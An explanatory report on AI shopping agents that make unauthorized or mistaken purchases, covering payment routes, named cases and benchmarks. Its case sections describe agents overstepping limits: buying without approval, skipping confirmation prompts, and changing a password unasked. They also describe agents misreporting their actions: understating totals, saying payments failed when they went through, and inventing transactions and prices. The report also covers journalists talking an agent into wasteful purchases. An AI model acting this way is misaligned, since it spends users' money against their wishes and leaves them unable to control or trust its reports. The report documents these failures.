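# Unauthorized and mistaken purchases by AI shopping and browsing agents

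## How does an AI agent come to spend a person's money?

A shopping agent is an AI system that can choose and buy goods for a person through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel through which one program sends structured requests to another). It usually combines a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with tools for searching, opening pages, filling in forms and paying. In ordinary online shopping, a person looks at the cart, sees the total and places the order. A shopping agent can place the order itself, and the user may first learn what it bought from the receipt.

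Companies began offering AI shopping and browsing agents to the public in 2025, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI, Amazon and Meta each had one that could make purchases. These agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, pay too much, or buy without being asked. The mistakes an agent can make, and who can notice them, depend a good deal on how it reaches the checkout.

### Four routes to a checkout

The most general kind is the browser agent, which operates a website much as a person does. The software loads a page, passes its text or a screenshot to the model, turns the model's answer into a click or a keystroke, and repeats this until the task ends. OpenAI's Operator worked this way. So does ChatGPT's later "agent mode", which navigates websites and prompts the user to log in when needed, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*. Once the user has logged in to a shop that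 keeps a card on file, the agent can buy things without the card number. It presses the same button the user would, and the shop may not be able to tell that a program pressed it. Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Muse, partly because it did not identify itself while browsing, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What to know before using AI agents for holiday shopping*.

A chatbot with built-in payment works differently. According to OpenAI, a user of Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that has since closed, asked a shopping question, tapped "Buy" on a product that supported the feature, and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. The order went to the shop through a programming interface, so the model did not have to navigate a checkout page. However, this method works only with shops that have joined. OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Wallet combines the two methods. The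 agent prepares the merchant's standard checkout and then pays there with a substitute card number.

Retailers also run their own assistants. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys a product automatically once it falls to a price the user has set, while Google's Universal Cart watches prices and stock at several merchants but leaves the buying to the user, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart, which relays an AOL article. When a shop runs the assistant, it already has the card, the address and the catalogue, so no outside company's agent needs access. Unusually, an automatic purchase may happen weeks after the user's one-time agreement, when the user no longer needs the product or has bought it elsewhere.

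In the fourth route, the agent pays from a wallet of stablecoins instead of with a card. Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The agent signs a transfer with a secret key, and a shared ledger records it, often within seconds. This suits small payments between programs, such as for data or computing time. Card companies want that business too. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) mentions AI coding agents that buy computing services as a possible later use of Visa's tools. No card issuer can reverse a stablecoin transfer, so the buyer can't recover the money from a wrong purchase unless the seller chooses to return it or a separate escrow arrangement exists.

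### One card payment, from instruction to chargeback

When Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a customer who tells ChatGPT they want wireless headphones for under $150, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV's site. A payment for such an order passes through seven steps, and somebody can stop it at most of them.

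1. The user gives the instruction and, at some point, access to a card. The user can stop the purchase here by withholding the card, or by asking for suggestions only.

2. The agent searches and fills a cart. It can stop if nothing fits the request, or ask a question if the request is unclear. The merchant can also turn it away. Amazon does not let outside agents buy on its site, and United Airlines said it would keep them out of its ticket booking, according to UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*, which relays CNBC.

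3. Some products then show the user an approval prompt, a stop at which the agent must ask before it pays. In ChatGPT Wallet the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Only then does the card network issue a payment token, a substitute for the card number, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes. An automatic purchase at a preset price has no such stop at the moment of payment.

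4. The merchant requests authorization. Its payment processor sends the card number or token and the amount through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank checks the account and looks for signs of fraud. It can decline. If it approves, it sets the amount aside, but no money has moved yet. The merchant's own fraud screening can reject the order too, and The Paypers notes that such systems may flag legitimate agent purchases by mistake.

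5. The merchant captures the payment, which means that it claims the amount the bank set aside. Many shops do this when they ship the goods. Until then a user who spots the error can cancel, if the shop allows it, and the merchant can release the hold.

6. Settlement follows, usually within a few days: the money passes from the cardholder's bank to the merchant's bank. From here on nobody can stop the payment. The merchant can only refund it.

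7. If the merchant refuses, the cardholder can dispute the charge with the issuing bank. When the bank accepts the dispute it reverses the payment, which is a chargeback, and the merchant can contest the reversal with evidence of its own.

Each party in this sequence knows less than the one before it about what the user wanted. The agent has the user's instructions, the merchant sees a cart, and the bank ordinarily sees a merchant, an amount and some data about the card and the device. The bank can't tell from a $129 electronics charge whether the headphones are wired or wireless. Signed mandates and agent credentials are attempts to pass more information to the later parties. A signed mandate is a digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy, and an agent credential is cryptographic proof that a request comes from a known agent.

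### Unauthorized and mistaken purchases

In the card system, "authorization" means the bank's approval of a payment. From here on, an *unauthorized purchase* means one that the user gave the agent no authority to make, even if the bank approved the payment. A *mistaken purchase* is one that the agent was allowed to attempt, but whose item, quantity, price, seller or terms differ from what the user asked for.

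Lawyers and banks may define an unauthorized purchase differently. Infostart, relaying AOL, warns that protection against unauthorized card charges may not apply when an agent buys something by mistake, because the user gave it permission to spend. In June 2026, Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya told a panel that there were "no standards" for who is liable when an agent buys something the user did not intend (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

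Suppose a user gives an agent Forestell's request, "buy wireless headphones for under $150". The order can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the agent does | User pays | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | Buys a wired pair | $129 | Mistaken |
| Overspend | Buys a $149 pair, to which the checkout adds shipping and a warranty | $171 | Mistaken |
| Duplicate | Retries the checkout and buys two pairs at $139 each | $278 | Mistaken |
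| No order | Buys a pair although the user, this time, asked only for a comparison | $139 | Unauthorized |

The prices and failures are invented for illustration, and later sections test each safeguard against them. Spending $171 and buying a second pair both count as mistaken here because the user did ask the agent to buy headphones, and the agent carried out the task wrongly. A user could fairly argue that they authorized neither. In three of the four cases, no single payment exceeds $150, so a $150 limit on each payment would not stop them.

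### From Operator to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Operator in early 2025 and added agent mode to ChatGPT later that year. On 29 September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, at first for sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and promised to add more than a million merchants from the e-commerce platform Shopify "soon", according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). By mid-November Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus had an Auto Buy function. A year later Amazon's automatic buying was called Alexa for Shopping.

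OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026. The Associated Press story attributes this to errors in the process and a 4% fee on each sale, which merchants thought too high. OpenAI turned instead to merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT and to better product search, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). We can learn little from this about how well agents buy unsupervised, because a person confirmed every Instant Checkout order.

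The Visa partnership of 10 June 2026 had a wider planned reach. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* that agents in OpenAI's products would "in principle" be able to pay at any of more than 175 million merchant locations, within caps and merchant restrictions that the user sets. Some coverage implied that agents could already do this, but Axios wrote that they could "eventually" complete transactions without a manual checkout each time. Two days after the announcement, Kahn reported that Matt Maher, who runs a retail technology research firm, thought customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, because of security protocols, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents.

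Meta's Muse, a general personal agent whose tasks include shopping, arrived in September 2026. Its first prompts include an offer to connect the user's email and calendar, Iowa Public Radio reports. Meta says that it stores card numbers separately and that the AI never views them directly.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Purchases are made through "dots", always-on agents inside ChatGPT. At launch, the wallet was available only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, and OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within a spending cap or a time period. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* says users can already set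 spending limits and recurring purchases, but its step-by-step account has the user approve each purchase, which fits the other reports better. At the end of 2026, ChatGPT Wallet therefore still required the user's approval for every purchase, whereas Amazon's assistant could buy from Amazon's own shop without asking each time.

### How many people let an agent buy

Few people let AI agents buy things for them, according to every survey available, though the figures measure different things. Salesforce, a business software company that sells shopping agents to retailers, polled more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in 2026. Of these, 31% had tried a personal AI agent, and 19% of those users, or about 6% of everyone polled, had used it at the payment stage, according to *Salesforce* (2026) by the Greek business site Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.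 Yet 8% of people in the same survey said they had let AI make purchases on their behalf, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). The gap is most likely due to the wording, since someone may have bought through an AI tool that they would not call a personal agent.

The National Retail Federation (NRF), the trade association of American retailers, has published much larger numbers, but for a much broader question. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026) reports that 49% of holiday shoppers in the NRF's November survey planned to use AI in some way for their winter holiday shopping. For the Thanksgiving weekend alone, the figure is 59%, from a poll of 7,956 adults, who named recommendations, gift ideas, price comparison and budgeting as uses, according to NDTV Profit's *Cyber Monday*. Only 6% of those who use AI also buy with it, and 45% said that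 nothing would persuade them to let AI make the purchase, according to NRF figures reported by Infostart. If the 6% refers to the same group as the 49%, that is roughly 3% of holiday shoppers.

Survey results vary even more on whether people would let AI buy things for them. The marketing company Zeta asked 2,000 American adults who already use AI for shopping about letting it buy gifts within a budget. Half would allow this if they approved each purchase first, and 9% would allow it without review, as The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* reports. The polling firm YouGov found that 5% of shoppers would be comfortable with AI making a purchase after they approved it, and 4% with it buying without asking, according to Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving*. The results for purchases with approval depend heavily on who is asked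 and how, but those for purchases without approval are fairly close.

The logistics company Radial found that 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done so, according to Chain Store Age's *Consumer use agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest*. Figures for actual use probably combine different kinds of purchase, because a person who tapped "Buy" in a chat window and a person whose agent bought something overnight could both say that AI had made a purchase for them.

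In the Salesforce survey, 36% of personal-agent users had set up a credit card for the agent alone as a precaution, while 9% had given the agent unlimited access to their financial details.

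## What unwanted purchases have agents made in real use?

Evidence of unwanted purchases ranges from a named buyer, an itemised bill and an admission from the company that built the agent to a single sentence about one person's post. First-hand journalism is the best evidence so far, because the reporter used the agent and saw the charge. Confirmation from the company makes such a case stronger. A single user's post is weak evidence even when the user is probably telling the truth, because perhaps nobody else has checked the order.

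| Case | Amount | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's egg order, February 2025 | $31.43 | Unauthorized | First-hand journalism, confirmed by OpenAI |
| Muse's double hotel booking, September 2026 | $408 plus taxes for the extra room | Mistaken (duplicate) | First-hand journalism |
| Muse's Airbnb booking, reported November 2026 | Not reported | Unauthorized | One employee's internal post, seen by Reuters |
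| Tasklet agent's Davos speaking slot | $30,000 | Mistaken (price) | Newspaper report about a named user |

### The egg order

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator in February 2025 to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and giving it his address. Operator needed him to log in to the grocery delivery services so it could search them. When he did, he didn't think about the credit cards he had saved there, which Operator could now use.

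Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to the delivery service Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The $31.43 total consisted of $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, $3 for priority handling and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees.

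This is the "no order" failure from the headphones example. Fowler had let Operator add eggs to a cart on a different site, but only to see a price, so he had not authorized this purchase. Even if he had wanted to buy, the order would have been a mistaken purchase, because he had asked for the cheapest eggs and Operator paid extra for priority.

An approval prompt should have stopped the order. OpenAI says that Operator must ask the user to confirm before any "significant" or irreversible action, including purchases. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that OpenAI knew of other missed prompts, but we can't tell how many involved money, since the same rule covers sending emails. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better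 detection of ambiguous requests. The eggs were charged to Fowler's card and delivered, and his article mentions no refund.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, also has an entry on the case. *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to 7 February 2025 and says the user had asked for a price comparison. It attributes the failure to a "lack of capability or robustness", a label that software assigned automatically. The entry adds no independent evidence, because its only source is Fowler's article.

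### Two bookings by Muse

Meta released its Muse agent on 8 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Four days later, The Information published *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, a journalist's account of booking a hotel with it. The events below come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and no person read before publication, so some details could be wrong.

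The journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, California, and passed on his card details through a process involving the bank Chase and the payment company Stripe. According to an error message Muse then displayed, the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, saving him $408 plus taxes and fees. Le Fil IA reports no response from Meta.

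Muse is supposed to seek the user's approval before it confirms a purchase, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*. It is unclear whether Muse asked before each booking. An approval prompt might not have helped the journalist much without a correct report of the first payment, because a user who has just read that a payment failed has good reason to approve another attempt.

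The Airbnb booking is a more serious complaint, but there is much less evidence for it. It comes from a November 2026 Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done against their wishes. Many came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds the agent. One employee reported that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Reuters does not give the price, the employee's original request, or who paid, and Infostart's later retelling adds no further details.

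An approval prompt should have applied in this case too. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples Reuters collected "isolated incidents". He said that many of the messages in which employees thought they saw other people's data were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Hallucination may explain a strange message about a bank balance, but not a booking. Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

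Employees also reported that Muse had told users about transactions that never took place, and had made up prices for products they did buy, which cost them money. This makes the posts harder to use as evidence, because a message from the agent isn't enough to show that it placed an unwanted order. The user needs to have seen a charge or a confirmation from the seller. The employee with the Airbnb booking may well have had one, and Meta's reply did not specifically deny the case, but the account comes from one person's post.

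Meta had some warning that Muse could act without permission. Two people with knowledge of an August meeting told The Indian Express that executives knew that in a recent test Muse had changed a user's password without asking. Meta says it delayed the release by several months to get the product right.

Muse has shown the same fault when selling. In late September 2026, it accepted a low offer for a keyboard that Matt Robb of Toronto had listed on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer Robb's address and wrongly told him that Robb was home, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, which is based on Robb's own posts. The buyer left angry and the sale fell through. Meta replied that Robb had authorized Muse to send messages on his behalf, Infostart reports. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb says a standing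 message setting let Muse arrange the pickup, but that he had expected it to ask again before anyone came to his building.

### The $30,000 speaking slot

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology startup, told an AI agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. This is the largest sum in any of these cases, but it may never have been paid. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* relays the story from the New York Times and does not say whether Heyneman paid, withdrew or persuaded the organizers to let him off.

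Heyneman was using Tasklet, a service that automates routine business tasks. The case counts as a mistaken purchase here because he asked for a slot, but not at that price. A spending limit or an approval prompt would have been the obvious safeguard, but CBS News doesn't say whether Tasklet offered either, or whether Heyneman had told the agent what he could spend. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, said that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Without the prompt, it's hard to know whether that happened here. Lee also said that his company does not yet recommend using agents for shopping, and that he likes to control where his own money goes.

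We also don't know how the agent agreed to the fee. If it agreed by email, a limit on Heyneman's card would not have stopped it, because the agent would have committed him to the price before any payment began.

### Shop agents with their own budget

An agent that runs a shop has permission to buy stock without asking the owner about each order, but the owner can still object to what it buys and how much it spends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested this arrangement with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company.

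Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a first phase in which a Claude model, which staff called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below what it had paid. Anthropic reports that this caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Nothing had barred Claudius from buying the cubes, but it had quoted prices without looking up their cost.

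The loss came out of the shop's own balance. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, although it thought better tools and prompts could fix many of the failures. The purchases were less independent than they looked, because Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to the model, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails.

Anthropic's follow-up report *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models and better research tools. Claudius could now use a web browser, but Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so it always had to check with a human before buying. The shop became more successful, but Claudius came close to some bad commitments. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash,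 were ready to go ahead, with draft terms of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. Then another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee who would guard the shop against theft, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

In both cases an employee saw the conversation and stopped the deal before payment came up. Seymour Cash was a weak safeguard. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and Anthropic notes that the two agents, which used the same underlying model, shared many blind spots.

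Anthropic's employees grew tired of trying to trick Claudius, so the company handed it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in November 2025. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Reporters talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", according to a copy of the Journal's article on the Greek news site To Vima. Claudius also approved buying a live betta fish and bottles of wine. All of these arrived, and it gave them away. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

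A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person agreed to the purchase or the limit failed. The limit also applied to each purchase, not the total. Claudius spent more than twice its budget, according to AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine*. Income from sales could explain part of that, but the figures suggest that nothing outside the model firmly capped its spending. The loss from the goods the newsroom got for free came out of the shop's budget.

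Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the trial lasted three weeks. The AI Incident Database lists it as incident 1313 in *Andon Labs*. The trial is good evidence that determined people can talk an agent into wasting money, but we can learn little from it about ordinary shoppers, who want their agent to succeed. Anthropic chose the newsroom because it was adversarial and outside the company's control. Anthropic had also not added any new defences against manipulation.

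In 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune editors and reporters try a different buying agent, Vendo, which was meant to buy essential items for conference attendees. The journalists tried to break it, but it refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana (Fortune, 2026). In the Wall Street Journal trial, by contrast, Claudius had offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray. But refusing an obviously unsuitable item is probably easier than noticing a bad deal. The first version of Claudius also turned down orders for sensitive items in the same month that it lost money on metal cubes.

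### What case reports cannot show

Two popular stories do not count as cases because neither comes with a named user or a document. In one, a "life optimizer" agent went on a $3,000 spending spree. In the other, which Sujith's *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake* retells, an agent enrolled its user in more than $8,000 of courses.

The cases that do count are not a fair sample of what agents buy. Two of the buyers were journalists who wrote about trying an agent, one was a startup founder, and one worked for the company that made the agent. A person whose agent pays $6 too much for shampoo may never notice and is unlikely to contact a newspaper. On the other hand, orders that went right and bad orders that an approval prompt caught are also unlikely to be reported. Case reports can therefore show that a safeguard has failed, but we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

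To calculate a real-world rate, we would need the number of unwanted purchases and the total number of purchases agents made over the same period. It is unclear whether any card network, bank or AI company has published a count of disputed agent purchases. OpenAI's "occasionally" and Meta's "isolated incidents" came without figures. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 1.8 million people were using Muse every day in October 2026, according to The Indian Express, but this figure doesn't include how many of them bought anything.

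Without the missing numbers, a few press reports in the autumn of 2026 would be compatible with very different error rates. Suppose 1% of those daily users had Muse buy one thing on a given day, which makes 18,000 purchases. If one in 1,000 went wrong, there would be 18 unwanted purchases a day, or about 540 a month. If one in 100,000 went wrong, there would be about five a month.

A count of disputed payments would help, but it would miss many failures. The hotel in Santa Monica cancelled the second room, so the journalist did not need to dispute the charge with his bank. Fowler mentions no dispute over his eggs either. Banks would also have trouble identifying payments that agents made through a user's own account.

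## How often do agents pick the wrong product in tests?

Researchers can calculate error rates from tests, but not from case reports, because tests record successful attempts as well as failures. The Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which Visa published on 5 November 2026, compares AI models on a set of shopping tasks and is one of the tests closest to an ordinary shopping request. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. In about 23% of all runs, they made a purchase without good grounds.

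### Visa's benchmark

Visa gave 22 models from 12 AI labs 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 990 runs. The simulated customer doesn't reveal everything at the start. In one task, the customer wants a new TV, mentions that a relative recommended a brand, and has a membership with a supplier. The model has to ask questions to learn that the customer also has a budget, plays games, and needs HDR10+ (a video format) for family videos.

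To pass, a model must uncover every requirement that Visa wrote into the task and then make the right decision, which is to buy nothing if no product fits. A model that buys a suitable TV without asking about the budget fails, because Visa counts this as a lucky guess. Likewise, an agent asked for wireless headphones under $150 could buy a pair that meets both conditions and still fail if it never learned that the customer wanted them for running.

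Visa's percentages imply roughly the following split:

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 566 | 57.2% |
| Failed and bought something | About 229 | 23% |
| Failed without buying | About 195 | 20% |

The second row comes from Visa's finding that 54% of failed runs still ended in a purchase. If every passing run had also ended in a purchase, there would have been about 795 purchases, 29% of them unjustified. Some passing runs were presumably correct decisions to buy nothing, so the true share of unjustified purchases is probably higher.

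Some of the failed purchases may have been products that suited the customer, bought by a model that hadn't asked enough questions. The 23% is therefore an upper limit on how often the models bought an unsuitable product in this test, and the 29% isn't the share of products that were wrong. Veja's *Agentes de IA naufragam em teste de compras autônomas promovido pela Visa* compares the failed purchases to ordering football boots and receiving dress shoes, but that may not describe all of them.

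The best models passed 82.2% of their runs (37 of 45) and the worst passed 28.9% (13 of 45). Visa did not name the models in its press release, so shoppers can't use these scores to choose one. Each model did 45 runs on only 15 tasks, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance.

The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model must uncover every requirement to pass. The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest, so even the more expensive models failed about one run in three.

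The figures in Visa's Taiwanese release are slightly lower, with a pass rate of 56.6% and 53% of failed runs ending in a purchase, according to UDN's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*. That is 560 passes, six fewer than in the English release, though the best and worst scores are the same. The average for the five models that uncovered the most requirements drops from 70.2% to 68%, or about five runs, so most of the difference seems to come from a few strong models. Visa may have regraded some of their runs between the two releases, but it doesn't explain the difference in either. In both releases, unjustified purchases made up 23% of all runs.

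These figures may not predict what happens in real shops. As the French technology site Menow points out, the test measures product choice and doesn't show that nearly half of real purchases made on an AI's advice would be bad. A real user may give more detail than the customers in Visa's test, or see the product and reject it. The test also currently ends before checkout, payment and order placement, which Visa plans to add, so it could detect a mistake like the wired headphones but not the overspend or the duplicate order.

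Visa also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells services for agent payments, including payment authorization and fraud monitoring for purchases through ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). It's hard to say which way this would bias the benchmark, because poor results make safeguards easier to sell, but Visa also wants people to trust agents with their cards. In September, Visa's product chief wrote that people's reluctance to let AI buy for them is "not a question of AI model capabilities" (Forestell, 2026). The results Visa published two months later suggest that capabilities are at least part of the question.

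### The same task, three times

A model that had already passed one of Visa's tasks often failed when it tried again. Models passed all three attempts in 113 of the 330 combinations of model and task (34.2%).

If every attempt independently had a 57.2% chance of passing, all three would pass 18.7% of the time (0.572 × 0.572 × 0.572). If models always repeated their first result, all three would pass 57.2% of the time. The actual rate is 34.2%, which shows that some models handle some tasks reliably, while on others the result varies from one attempt to the next.

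The 113 reliable combinations account for 339 of the 566 passes. The other 227 passes, or 40%, came from models that failed the same task at least once. One satisfactory purchase therefore gives a user only limited reason to trust an agent with the same request next month.

Researchers use "pass^k" to mean the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. Most benchmarks for agents that operate a computer can't measure this because they report only single runs, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). Two recent tests involving business software do measure it, with similar results. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 tasks 20 times each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the best record, solving 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

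OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on consistency, at 46.9%. It mostly failed the same tasks each time. Shoppers could handle this more easily than random failures, because they could learn which purchases to make themselves. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer-management tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 85.5% of the time on average and solved 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds. If each attempt had succeeded independently at its average rate, it would have solved about 63% of tasks in all three.

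Neither test involves shopping, so their scores don't apply directly to it. But the tests include some of the strongest models of 2026, and even those didn't reliably repeat their successes.

### Requirements the user doesn't state

Current agents rarely ignore a simple requirement that the user has stated and the shop displays. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock online shop called ACES. They asked models to buy a product within a budget, in a given colour or from a given brand, and ran 50 trials for each combination of task and product category. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no errors. An agent as capable as these should be able to follow a request for a wireless product under $150 if the search results show both details.

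Requirements that the user only implies are much harder for agents to meet. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, on long shopping tasks in which the user does not state everything they want. The models' average accuracy was 51.8% when a request contained at most one implied requirement and 27.2% when it contained three or more. Adding requirements that the user stated outright did not have this effect.

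Asking the user more questions may not help agents pick the right product. In the same test, GPT-5.4 asked something in every task, usually near the start, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 searched first and asked in only 10–20% of tasks. The models that asked early did no better on hidden requirements, but they almost always finished, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 84.6% of tasks within the 100-step limit. Nearly all the models also read the user's profile, which contained some of the hidden information, but they often failed to apply it.

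This is compatible with Visa's finding that models which uncover more requirements pass more often, because Visa measured what the models learned, not how many questions they asked. A question at the start may also be less useful, because the agent hasn't yet seen which differences between the products matter. An agent buying headphones might ask about the colour and only later find that half the pairs under $150 don't work with the user's phone.

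*RealWorldShop* (2026), another benchmark for shopping agents, contains rules that address both problems. Under these rules, the agent asks a question if essential information is missing, such as the budget, size or compatibility. It then searches, checks each candidate against the user's firm requirements, and recommends only products that pass. If the user changes a requirement, the agent drops every candidate that no longer meets it. The final check matters as much as the questions because an agent can learn that the user needs wireless headphones and still put a wired pair in the cart.

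### Budgets, baskets and missing information

A budget is harder to stay within when it covers several products. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes an agent that had $1,000 to furnish an apartment with seven items, including a bed frame, a mattress and a desk. The agent chose them one at a time and stopped when it went over the budget, with some items still missing. Cheaper choices earlier would have left enough money for them.

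The paper instead recommends having the agent write a short program that compares whole combinations of products and discards those that cost too much. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the paper's own proposal, so it doesn't show how often agents make the mistake. Most shopping benchmarks don't show this either, because they concentrate on buying individual products, as *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) notes. That benchmark tests 11 agents on whole baskets with budgets and coupons.

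Agents can also choose the wrong product because they get facts about it wrong. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested ten models with web search on everyday consumer tasks and checked whether the sources they retrieved supported their claims. In the shopping tasks, 74% of the grading criteria concerned unsupported claims or broken links, according to Mercor (2025), the company that developed the index. Across shopping and gaming, GPT-5.1 did best, failing 29% of these criteria, and Gemini 3 Pro did worst, failing 62%. Newer models have since replaced both. The models recommended products and did not place orders, but an agent that mistakes wired headphones for wireless ones can buy the wrong pair even if it has understood the request.

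Agents sometimes pick the wrong product because the shop's page leaves out information they need. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that grades merchants' websites instead of agents, gives the example of an agent booking three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page shows the nightly rate and explains that it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax. The agent can't tell from that page whether the stay fits the budget, so it should look elsewhere or ask before booking.

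When an order on a live website goes over budget, it is often unclear how much of the error was the agent's. But agents have trouble with full costs even when adding them up is the task. Alibaba.com tested 13 models on 107 tasks from merchants' work, and the best, Claude Opus 5, finished 61.7% of them, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down*. Landed cost, the price of a product including shipping and import charges, was one of the weak points.

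### When several products fit the request

An agent asked to buy wireless headphones for less than $150 has dozens to choose from, and often there is no single right answer. In *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper of two hotels, a three-star, while DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose a more expensive four-star. Neither choice is a mistake if the user stated no preference, but the user could reasonably object if the agent chose a product because of where it appeared on the page.

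ACES was built mainly to study this. Its mock shop shows eight products in two rows of four, copied from real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. The agent sees a screenshot and is told to use its best judgment for a typical person and put one product in the cart.

Allouah and colleagues first gave AI agents choices with an obvious answer. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time. When the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick that product in about 15% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%. Larger differences led to fewer errors. These mistakes cost the user little when prices are nearly equal, but they show that an agent can overlook a better offer even when the products are otherwise identical.

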